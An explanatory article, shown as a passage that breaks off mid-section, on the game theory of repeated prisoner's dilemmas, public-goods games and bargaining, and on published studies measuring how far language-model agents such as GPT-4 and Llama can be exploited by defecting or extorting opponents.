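# Exploitability of cooperative language model agents in repeated games and negotiations

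## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, public-goods games and bargaining

A language model agent is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that chooses moves or makes offers in a game or negotiation. Its prompt sets out the rules and usually the history of play. Such agents usually open by cooperating, which benefits both sides as long as the other side cooperates too. An agent is exploitable to the extent that a self-interested opponent can gain more by defecting, drawing on a common fund without paying into it, lying, or holding out for a better price than by cooperating. Researchers test for this with games from economics and evolutionary biology, where fixed payoffs make each side's gains and losses easy to measure. Most of the evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game and price bargaining.

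### The prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a simple game 100 times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners to confess, to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

The game itself needs no prisoners. Two players choose at the same moment, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector takes the temptation T and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give this table (the row player's payoff comes first):

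| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player whose opponent cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning that a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

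The usual values also satisfy 2R > T + S, which matters when the game is repeated. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

### Why another round changes the answer

In a repeated game a player can answer today's defection tomorrow. How much that threat is worth depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. Suppose the opponent cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects for ever. Cooperating with it throughout earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in expectation over the whole game. Defecting at once, and from then on, earns 5 points now and 1 point in each later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

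δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

A game with δ = 1/2 lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation can be sustained even when the expected future is short. Against a milder opponent that only copies the last move it saw, the best deviation is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 points, then 0 when the opponent retaliates, then 5 again. This raises the threshold to (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. Some papers give the probability that the game stops after a round instead of the probability that it continues. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) writes this stopping probability as w, so δ = 1 − w, and its w = 0.01 means a game of 100 rounds on average.

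A likely next round makes cooperation worthwhile for a player only if the other's later behaviour depends on whether that player cooperates now. Two players who defect in every round are in equilibrium however large δ is, because neither can gain by cooperating alone.

In theory, the argument fails if both players know which round is last. If they know the game lasts exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten because there is no future cooperation to protect. Since nothing they do in round nine can change what happens in round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, extends back to round one. It applies even if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, so experimenters who want an open-ended game give a stopping probability or say only that there will be "several rounds".

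People do not play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that human play in long games of fixed length differs little from play in open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds. It attributes the gap to the proof's assumptions that each player is sure the other is rational, and stays sure even after a long run of cooperation that a rational player would never have begun. The entry also describes a 1982 proof by Kreps and colleagues that if a player thinks there is some probability that the other simply copies moves, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. So an agent that cooperates through most of a ten-round game may be playing well. Cooperating in the tenth round is harder to justify as a way to score points because, as Pal and colleagues observe, defection is the best move there regardless of what a player believes about its opponent.

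### The textbook strategies

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history. The strategies that matter most here are memory-1 strategies, whose moves after the first round depend only on the previous round. Five entries describe each one completely, giving its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

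| Strategy | First round | Both cooperated | It cooperated, the other defected | It defected, the other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | C with a small probability q, otherwise D | C | C with probability q, otherwise D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
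| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | C | D | C | C |

Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, needs to remember only the previous round. It defects if either player defected in that round, so once it has defected, its own last move is enough to make it defect again.

Five of the seven rules are certain to defect in the round after an opponent's first defection, so only their later moves distinguish them. If the opponent defects once and then returns to cooperating, tit-for-tat and Forgiver each defect once and then cooperate again, while grim trigger defects in every remaining round. Win-stay lose-shift repeats a move that earned T or R and changes a move that earned P or S. Defecting against an opponent who has returned to cooperating earns T, so it keeps defecting until the opponent defects too. If the opponent never stops defecting, tit-for-tat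 keeps defecting as well, while Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift try cooperating again every second round. An agent can therefore be quick both to retaliate and to forgive, and a study that records only one of these gives a one-sided description of the agent.

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran tournaments between rules of this sort. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first tournament, for which he recruited mainly experts in game theory. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat won. It also won a second tournament of 63 entries, even though the entrants had all seen the first results and Axelrod had since removed the known final round. He attributed its success to four properties. It was nice, meaning it was never the first to defect; retaliatory,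 so rules that were not nice gained little from it; forgiving, so one defection did not end cooperation permanently; and clear, so other programs could easily predict it. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) extended the argument to biology, concluding that reciprocity can start among players who do not cooperate and can resist invasion once established.

Later work has weakened the case for tit-for-tat more than the case for the other three ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rerun of Axelrod's tournament for the twentieth anniversary of his book. In the competition closest to his original design, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty entries. The two best entries were complicated and adaptive, so clarity no longer looked like much of an advantage. No rule is best against every set of opponents. Always defecting is the best reply to opponents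 who ignore past moves, but it does worse than unconditional cooperation when all the opponents play grim trigger.

Tit-for-tat's other weakness is mistakes. If moves occasionally go wrong, one slip between two tit-for-tat players starts a long chain in which they take turns defecting. Over a long game, their average score falls to that of two random players, (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round. Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by forgiving a defection with probability q. Molander calculated in 1985 that q should be the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). At the usual payoffs these are 1/3 and 1/2, so q = 1/3. (The encyclopedia prints this formula but gives the answer as 25 percent, which does not follow from it.) If q is above 1/3, an opponent who defects every second round earns more than a steady cooperator.

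*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) turns Axelrod's adjectives into measures of how real players behave. A player is nice in a given game if it was not the first to defect. Its retaliatory score is the share of the opponent's unprovoked defections that it immediately answers with a defection. Its forgiving score rises when it cooperates again after a defection, and falls when it keeps defecting after the opponent has gone back to cooperating.

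### Public-goods games

The public-goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each put in. If everyone contributes everything, the pot doubles from 40 tokens to 80 and each player receives 20, whereas each keeps 10 if nobody contributes.

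If one player keeps all 10 tokens while the other three contribute theirs, the pot of 30 doubles to 60 and gives each player 15. The contributors end with 15, and the free-rider ends with 25 because it also has the 10 tokens it kept. Each contributed token returns only half a token to its contributor, so contributing nothing is the dominant choice. But it also returns half a token to each of the other three players, so the group gains from every contribution. Economists call this version linear because each token has the same effect however many are already in the pot. The dilemma holds whenever the multiplier is greater than one and smaller than the number of players.

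Retaliation is less targeted here than between two players. If one of the three contributors responds to the free-rider by withholding its own tokens in the next round, each player receives 10 from the pot. The free-rider's payoff drops from 25 to 20, but the payoffs of the two players who are still contributing also drop, from 15 to 10.

Some group dilemmas have a threshold instead. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* presents the tragedy of the commons as a case where each member benefits if enough members bear a cost, as when farmers keep their cows off a shared pasture. Most members still do better by free-riding most of the time, but a member does better by contributing if that contribution would tip the group over the threshold.

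### Price bargaining

A seller will not take less than 60 dollars for a used bicycle, and a buyer will not pay more than 100. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each still prefers a deal to none. The 40-dollar difference is the surplus, and the agreed price divides it between seller and buyer. At 70 dollars the seller gains 10 and the buyer 30, while at 95 the seller gains 35 and the buyer 5. If talks fail, neither gains anything. If the buyer's limit were 50 dollars, there would be no surplus, and any sale would leave at least one party worse off than no deal.

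Bargaining has no move that corresponds neatly to defection. If a seller will accept no less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $100, any price in between is better for both than no deal, so a player can lose badly in a negotiation that counts as a success. Normally neither side knows the other's limit, and a buyer who reveals a willingness to pay $100 gives the seller a reason to ask for $99. If the seller can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, backward induction predicts a price just under $100, since a buyer who cares only about money prefers a gain of one dollar to nothing. A buyer with a credible habit of refusing such offers would do better, but might sometimes lose the bicycle.

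### How a language model takes a seat at the table

An experimenter describes the game to the model in a written prompt. Pal and colleagues told the model that it was interacting with another agent over several rounds, that each side picked L or R, and how many points each combination earned. They also gave it both sides' choices from the previous round and asked for a single letter with no explanation. The other player is a fixed program, a person or another model, and the experimenter's software calculates the points and writes the next prompt. In bargaining, the prompt gives the agent its role and its own reservation price, and the agent replies with an offer, an acceptance or a refusal.

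In this arrangement, the prompt is the agent's whole memory of the game, and the experimenter decides how much it includes. Pal and colleagues supplied one round of history in most of their trials, two rounds in others, and the complete record in games played from start to finish. Fontana and colleagues supplied the most recent rounds and varied how many they included. They also tested whether the models understood the prompt by asking about the payoffs, past moves and running totals. The models answered most questions correctly at least 80 percent of the time, but only after the researchers added the totals to the prompt, because Llama 2 was bad at calculating them. Without such a check, a researcher can't tell from the record of play whether a bad move came from a generous strategy or from bad arithmetic.

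There are two ways to find out what strategy a model follows. Fontana and colleagues ran games of 100 rounds and described the resulting moves, repeating each game 100 times because the models' replies vary from run to run. Pal and colleagues asked for a move in each of the five memory-1 situations, fifty times per situation, and calculated the cooperation probabilities from the answers. Their method can be used to calculate how the inferred rule would fare against any opponent, including untested ones. However, it assumes that the model would behave the same way given a longer history, which only real play can test.

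The agent's behaviour depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. The dominance argument applies to a player who wants points, and a model pursues points only as far as its training and the prompt lead it to. Fontana and colleagues told their models to get as many points as possible in the long run, whereas Pal and colleagues, in their basic prompt, told theirs only that the final reward was the total number of points. Pal and colleagues also labelled the moves L and R to avoid the game's usual vocabulary, which appears in published work that models have been trained on, though models may still recognise the game from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" was added to the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 went from cooperating in all fifty opening rounds to cooperating in none.

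## How exploitability is measured

Exploitability can mean how much an opponent gains by taking advantage of an agent, or how much the agent loses when that happens. The two can differ greatly because an opponent may be able to drastically lower an agent's score while gaining almost nothing extra for itself.

### Gain, loss and the floor

The gain from exploiting an agent is the most that any opponent can earn per round against it, minus the 3 points the opponent would earn from mutual cooperation. It measures an opponent's incentive to exploit the agent. If the gain is zero, a self-interested opponent who knows the agent's strategy can do no better than cooperate.

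The loss from being exploited is the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 points minus what the agent earns per round against a particular opponent. The agent cannot always avoid this loss entirely. Against an opponent that always defects, the best reply is to defect too and collect P = 1, so even a perfect player loses 2 points a round.

That is a reason to record a third quantity, the agent's shortfall below P. A player who always defects gets either 1 or 5 in every round, so no opponent can push its average below 1. An agent that averages less than 1 has done worse than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

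The table below applies all three measures to four strategies, each playing against an opponent that always defects, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.99. Each figure is the expected total score divided by the expected game length of 100 rounds. The figures are calculated from the rules of the game, not taken from a published study.

| Agent's strategy | Defector earns | Agent earns | Gain from exploiting | Loss from being exploited | Shortfall below P |
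|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| Grim trigger | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| Forgiver | 3.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat and grim trigger lose the first round and defect in every later one, so the defector averages 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.04. The gain is zero in both rows because an opponent does best against either strategy by cooperating throughout, which earns 3 per round.

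Forgiver cooperates every second round, so the defector's payoff alternates between 5 and 1 and averages (5 + δ)/(1 + δ) = 5.99/1.99, or about 3.01. Forgiver's payoff alternates between 0 and 1 and averages δ/(1 + δ), or about 0.50. Over a game of average length, the defector ends up about 1 point better off than if it had cooperated, and Forgiver ends up about 250 points worse off. Win-stay lose-shift makes the same moves against a constant defector, so the results are the same.

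An opponent that cares only about its own points has very little reason either to exploit Forgiver or to avoid exploiting it. If an opponent defects out of spite or because of a programming error, its own score gives it no reason to stop.

### Equilibria, partners and rivals

Pal and colleagues define a Nash equilibrium strategy in the repeated game as one against which no other strategy earns more than its own copy does. A partner is an equilibrium strategy that also cooperates fully with its copy, so that each earns R. No opponent can earn more than R against a partner, so the gain from exploiting one is zero. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) note in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that anyone who plays against a partner maximises their own payoff by cooperating fully.

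A rival is a strategy that never earns less than any opponent it plays. Always defecting is a rival and an equilibrium, but not a partner, because two players who always defect get 1 point each. According to *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020), partners do well in large populations and rivals in head-to-head matches.

An agent can be a partner and still be harmed. In a game that never ends, a constant defector playing against Forgiver averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points per round, exactly what it would get by cooperating. No other opponent does better, so Forgiver is a partner in this game, even though it averages only half a point per round against the defector.

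At δ = 0.99 Forgiver stops being an equilibrium, because the defector collects its 5 before its 1 and the game sometimes ends in between. For a defection not to pay, the two rounds of exploitation and punishment must be worth no more than two rounds of cooperation, so T + δP ≤ R + δR. Rearranged, this is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 2/2 = 1,

and no game with any chance of ending satisfies it. The usual payoffs happen to put Forgiver exactly on the boundary. Pal and colleagues also analysed games that pay 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 to an exploited cooperator, 10 + x to the exploiter and x for mutual defection, which makes the threshold x/(10 − x). Their results for Forgiver fit the formula. At x = 4 it is an equilibrium both in the endless game and at δ = 0.99, at x = 5 only in the endless game, and at x = 6 in neither.

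A strategy may be labeled "not an equilibrium" whether an opponent's gain from deviating is a hundredth of a point or two points. For Forgiver at the usual payoffs, the gain is 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which grows from 0.01 at δ = 0.99 to 0.22 at δ = 0.8 and 0.67 at δ = 0.5. A study that reports only whether a strategy passes the equilibrium test omits the size of this gain, which is what matters to an opponent.

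Murase and Baek note that tit-for-tat and grim trigger can be both partners and rivals if nobody makes mistakes. This is only approximately true in a game that can end, where tit-for-tat finishes 5 points behind a constant defector because it never makes up its loss in the first round. Mistakes bring the two aims into conflict, because a partner has to forgive accidental defections while a rival has to punish deliberate ones, and neither can tell them apart. Using exhaustive search, Murase and Baek found more complex strategies that are both partners and rivals even when mistakes occur.

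### How much forgiveness is safe

Molander's limit of 1/3 on q, generous tit-for-tat's chance of forgiving a defection, comes from weighing what a defection gains the opponent against what retaliation costs it. Suppose the opponent defects once and then cooperates. It gains T − R = 2 points in the first of these rounds. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the opponent R − S = 3 points. In a very long game the defection does not pay as long as

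3(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1/3.

Constant defection sets a looser limit on q. A constant defector averages 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q points a round, which exceeds 3 only when q is above 1/2. An agent that forgives 40 percent of defections (q = 0.4) is therefore safe from a constant defector, who averages 2.6, but can be exploited by an opponent who defects every second round and averages (5 + 3 × 0.4)/2 = 3.1.

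If the game can end before the punishment comes, the limit tightens to q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 0.33 at δ = 0.99 and 0.17 at δ = 0.8. At δ = 2/3 the limit is zero, which allows no forgiveness, and plain tit-for-tat can only just sustain cooperation.

Keeping q at one third removes the opponent's gain, but the agent still has some avoidable loss. In a long game against a constant defector, the agent earns 1 point per round in the two thirds of rounds where it retaliates and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.67.

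The limit is hard to check against a real model because q must be estimated from a sample of answers. Llama 3.3 70B, whose inferred strategy resembled generous tit-for-tat, cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after the other player had exploited it. That is 26 percent, which is under the limit, but Pal and colleagues' confidence interval runs from 16 to 40 percent, so 50 trials are too few to tell whether the model's true q is above or below the limit.

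### Extortion

An opponent can also take an unfair share while cooperating often. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes zero-determinant strategies, a family of memory-1 strategies that force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does.

In a very long game between players X and Y, X's rate of cooperation is the same whether one counts from the first round or the second. So the difference between X's chance of cooperating in the next round and what X has just done (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) must average zero over the game. X's strategy fixes this difference for each possible outcome of a round. If X makes the differences proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs, that combination must also average zero.

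Suppose X wants its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times Y's. The quantity that must average zero is (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1). Press and Dyson's example scales it down by 26, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1:

| Last round | X's payoff − 1 | Y's payoff − 1 | Combination | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
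| X cooperated, Y defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against this strategy, X earns three points above 1 for every point Y earns above 1. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which gives Y about 1.91 points a round and X about 3.73. Compared with mutual cooperation, X gains 0.73 points a round and Y loses 1.09, both substantial amounts. X can't raise the extortion factor indefinitely, because Y's best score falls towards 1 as the factor grows, and at 1 Y has no reason to cooperate.

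Extortion works on opponents that adapt. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own score, and it ended up cooperating fully in every run they tried. Extortion fails against a player that sticks to tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat is itself a zero-determinant strategy, with an extortion factor of 1, so it forces the two scores to be equal. The extortioner's strategy forces its surplus to be three times the other player's. Both conditions can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so each player ends up with 1 point a round, which is 2 fewer than the extortioner could have had by cooperating.

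A player who suspects that X may be willing to change can also refuse to cooperate until X offers better terms, though this leaves both worse off. Refusing achieves nothing if X has fixed its strategy and no longer takes notice of what the other player does.

People often refuse to cooperate with extortionate strategies. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate, and the others used generous zero-determinant strategies, which never score more than the other player in the long run. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played, but people cooperated in only 34.2 percent of rounds against them, compared with 67.7 percent against the generous programs. *Evolutionary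 instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the experiment, gives the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, which convert directly to the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. On that scale, the two extortionate programs earned 1.92 and 2.08 points a round, less than the 2.35 and 2.37 earned by the two generous ones.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) identified conditions in which people give in to extortion. The experiment varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the 256 participants knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortion beat generosity only in the long games where participants knew, averaging 2.943 points a round against 2.263. The extortioners' average was still slightly below the 3 points a round from mutual cooperation, and they exceeded 3 only late in the game,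 averaging 3.127 over the last 60 rounds.

Extortion does no better when people take the extortioner's role. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, offered some players a bonus of 10 euros for finishing at least 10 percent ahead of their partner. Players who extorted did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated, but excluding the bonus, they earned less than generous players did in games without one. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts ended cooperation.

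An agent's vulnerability to extortion therefore depends on how it adapts over many rounds. An agent that learns to accept whatever raises its own score will give in, while one that reciprocates, as most of these students did, will sacrifice some of its score to resist. Ten rounds against an opponent that always defects provide little evidence of either tendency.

### Choosing an opponent for the test

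The simplest test uses a short list of fixed opponents. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Phelps and Russell that matched GPT-3.5 with four opponents: always defect, always cooperate, and two versions of tit-for-tat, one of which opens with a defection. The results are easy to interpret and to compare across models, but the list may omit an opponent that could exploit the agent. For example, a constant defector gains nothing against a generous tit-for-tat agent with q = 0.4, so the test reveals that agent's weakness only if the list includes an opponent that defects every second round.

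Fontana and colleagues used opponents that cooperate at random with a fixed probability, which they varied from game to game. This shows how sensitive an agent is to the other side's overall level of cooperation. But a random opponent ignores what the agent does, so retaliation cannot deter it, and it cannot find a weakness and exploit it again. Random play can also hide harm. Against an opponent that tosses a coin each round, Forgiver averages 2 points a round, four times what it gets against a constant defector, because half of its retaliatory defections come when the opponent cooperates and so earn 5 points.

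Pal and colleagues inferred a memory-1 strategy for each model, then drew a million memory-1 opponents at random and counted how many earned more against that strategy than it earned against a copy of itself. For Forgiver, the share was about 2 percent at δ = 0.99, 22 percent at 0.9, half at 0.8 and 100 percent at 0.5. Sampling covers a much wider range of opponents than a list of familiar strategies, but the share doesn't show how much the exploiters gain. Always cooperating also scores 100 percent, but its best exploiter gains 2 points a round, while Forgiver's gains 0.67 at δ = 0.5.

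The sample can also miss rare exploiters. At δ = 0.99, fewer than 0.01 percent of the sampled opponents profited from the strategy inferred for Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet that strategy was not an equilibrium. An exact check of a memory-1 strategy takes little compute, because at least one best reply is always a deterministic memory-1 strategy, and there are only 2⁵ = 32 of those. A longer memory does not help the opponent, as Press and Dyson also showed. If the agent's strategy depends on the last two rounds, the number of opponents to check rises to 2²¹, or about two million. In both cases the check applies only to the inferred strategy, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved differently when its prompt contained two rounds of history.

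Training an opponent against the agent does not require writing down the agent's strategy. The opponent plays many games and keeps the changes to its strategy that raise its score. It can learn to exploit habits that depend on a long history or on the players' messages to each other. Whatever it earns above 3 is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Failing to find a gain is weaker evidence, because the training may have been too short or may have settled on a mediocre strategy.

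Measured exploitability also depends on what the opponent is trained to do. An opponent trained to raise its own score against Forgiver at δ = 0.99 can gain only 0.01 points over cooperating. It could easily settle on cooperation, and the researcher would record Forgiver as unexploitable. An opponent trained to lower Forgiver's score would learn to defect in every round, which holds Forgiver to 0.50.

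## How models respond when the other player defects

Studies differ on how forgiving language models are. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection. Fontana and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and kept cooperating despite quite a lot of defection. The two teams tested different models against different opponents. Akata and colleagues' best-known opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, while Fontana and colleagues' opponents defected at random, at a fixed rate, for 100 rounds. Both teams also tried an opponent that defected in every round.

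An agent's behaviour against one of these opponents is a poor guide to its behaviour against another. The table below gives the percentage of rounds in which six textbook strategies would cooperate in a 100-round game. The figures were calculated from the strategies' rules, not taken from a published study.

| Agent's strategy | Opponent defects in round one only | Opponent defects at random in 20% of rounds | Opponent always defects |
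|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 80 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 99 | 87 | 34 |
| Forgiver | 99 | 83 | 50 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Win-stay lose-shift looks as harsh as grim trigger against a partner who defects once, but it cooperates in half of all rounds against an opponent who defects at random or always. Tit-for-tat and Forgiver look alike in the first two columns and differ only against constant defection. The same model can therefore look unforgiving in one study and soft in another because the studies used different opponents, even if neither made a mistake.

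### A partner who defects once

Akata and colleagues told each model that it would play ten rounds with the same player. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 points and the cooperator got none. The choices had the neutral names F and J, and the model answered with a single letter. The 2023 preprint covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 added Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, but all five models were old by then.

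When the partner defected only in round one, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the other nine. It finished with 90 points to the partner's 10. If it had defected once in reply and then gone back to cooperating, as tit-for-tat does, each side would have finished with 74 points, 16 fewer for GPT-4 and 64 more for the partner.

Akata and colleagues point out that permanent defection is the equilibrium strategy when both players know the game lasts ten rounds. This fits GPT-4's moves after the defection but does not explain them, because a player reasoning by backward induction would defect from the start against everyone. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, including the last round, where defecting could not have been punished. Its record in these games matches grim trigger.

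The result also depends on the partner never retaliating. If the partner had defected in round one and then played tit-for-tat, GPT-4's nine defections would have earned it 10 points in round two and 5 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 50. Ignoring the first defection and cooperating throughout would have earned 72. Refusing to forgive therefore raises an agent's score against a partner who cooperates whatever happens, but lowers it against one who retaliates. Akata and colleagues' test shows whether a model will restore cooperation, but not whether it can identify when doing so would earn more points.

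Akata and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording had caused this harshness. They shuffled the order of the options, changed the letters, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and explicit goals, lengthened the game and described the payoffs in words. They concluded that no particular feature of the prompt was responsible. However, their chart of the labels and currencies shows that both players cooperated in more than 10 percent of rounds in two versions that paid in coins, and in at most 10 percent in every other version.

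Telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes had a clearer effect. In Akata and colleagues' experiment, it then began cooperating again in round three. Economists have found that people also forgive more readily when they know the other side's moves can go wrong. GPT-4 still retaliated once before cooperating again, so its moves matched tit-for-tat's, and it would have scored 74 instead of 90.

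In another version, Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that the other player wanted to cooperate again. They told GPT-4 in advance that this player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 still defected in all ten rounds, which gives the highest possible score against that partner. The result does not show whether GPT-4 was calculating its best reply or treating the announced defection as though it had already happened.

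Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of a coordination game against GPT-4. The participants knew their opponent might be a person or a machine. Some played GPT-4 with its ordinary prompt, and others played a version prompted to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides cooperated somewhat more often when GPT-4 made predictions, but the participants' average scores did not differ detectably between the two versions. Participants were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. Akata and colleagues compared the two prompts but did not test how much a person could gain by defecting against either, so these games do not measure exploitability.

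### Opponents who defect at random

An agent has to decide how much defection to tolerate, because a single defection could be a mistake but defection in a fifth of all rounds is harder to excuse. Fontana and colleagues measured this tolerance in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo by pairing them with opponents that cooperated at random, at rates from 0% to 100%. The prompt showed the ten most recent rounds.

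Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated in 40 percent of rounds or fewer, but its cooperation rose steeply once the opponent's rate passed 60 or 70 percent. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds even with opponents that defected most of the time, and it did not always cooperate even with one that never defected. Both models were especially forgiving of opponents that cooperated in more than 70 percent of rounds. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds with every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with the one that never did.

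Llama 3's sudden jump is what grim trigger would produce. Against an opponent who defects in 10 percent of rounds, grim trigger cooperates for ten rounds on average before it meets a defection, then defects in the other ninety, for a cooperation rate of 10 percent. Only an opponent who never defects gets more than a brief spell of cooperation. Fontana and colleagues estimated which textbook strategy best fitted each record of play, and grim trigger was the best fit for Llama 3 at every level of hostility. Llama 3 therefore treated defections much as GPT-4 did, although the study describes models as nicer than humans.

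The strategy that best fit the play of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 was grim trigger when the opponent cooperated in less than about 60 percent of rounds, and unconditional cooperation when it cooperated more often. No memory-1 strategy behaves this way, because a player that remembers only the previous round cannot estimate how often its opponent defects. The two models seem to have tolerated defection up to a certain rate and stopped cooperating beyond it.

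Fontana and colleagues' measures of character explain what kind of tolerance this was. The retaliatory score, or the share of unprovoked defections that a player answers at once, is

retaliatory = reactions / provocations.

The forgiving score weighs forgiven defections against penalties. A player receives a penalty each time it keeps defecting after the opponent has returned to cooperation. GPT-4's game against the one-time defector would have one provocation, one reaction, no forgiven defections and eight penalties, one for each of rounds 3 to 10.

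Tit-for-tat is nice, forgiving and retaliatory, but by these measures none of the three models showed all of these traits at once against any opponent. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving only with opponents who seldom defected, and they often did not retaliate against those opponents. Forgiving without retaliating gives the opponent no reason to stop defecting. At the usual payoffs, an opponent who defects in one round out of five against an agent that always cooperates averages 3.4 points a round, 0.4 more than from mutual cooperation, while the agent averages 2.4.

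The measures can also mislead. Fontana and colleagues call a player troublemaking when it defects after the opponent has cooperated. Llama 3 scored high on this trait against every opponent that ever defected. But a grim trigger player, which never defects first, also scores as troublemaking, because once the opponent has defected it defects for the rest of the game, even when the opponent cooperates. All three models rarely defected first.

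Because random opponents ignore the agent's moves, defecting in every round scores highest against them. Against an opponent who cooperates 90 percent of the time, constant defection averages 4.6 points a round and constant cooperation averages 2.7. Llama 3's harshness was therefore good play in these games, but it would have lost the model many points against a reciprocating partner who defected once by mistake. Fontana and colleagues also take their human data from earlier experiments in which people mostly played other people, so "more cooperative than humans" is a comparison of behaviour towards different kinds of opponent.

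### Constant defection

The behavior of an opponent that never cooperates is unambiguous. Forgiving it does not restore cooperation, and every cooperative move after the first few only loses points. Akata and colleagues tested models against this opponent, as well as the one-time defector and a program that always cooperated. The table shows the percentage of the ten rounds in which each model defected against the constant defector, and the points each side earned. If both sides had cooperated in every round, each would have earned 80 points.

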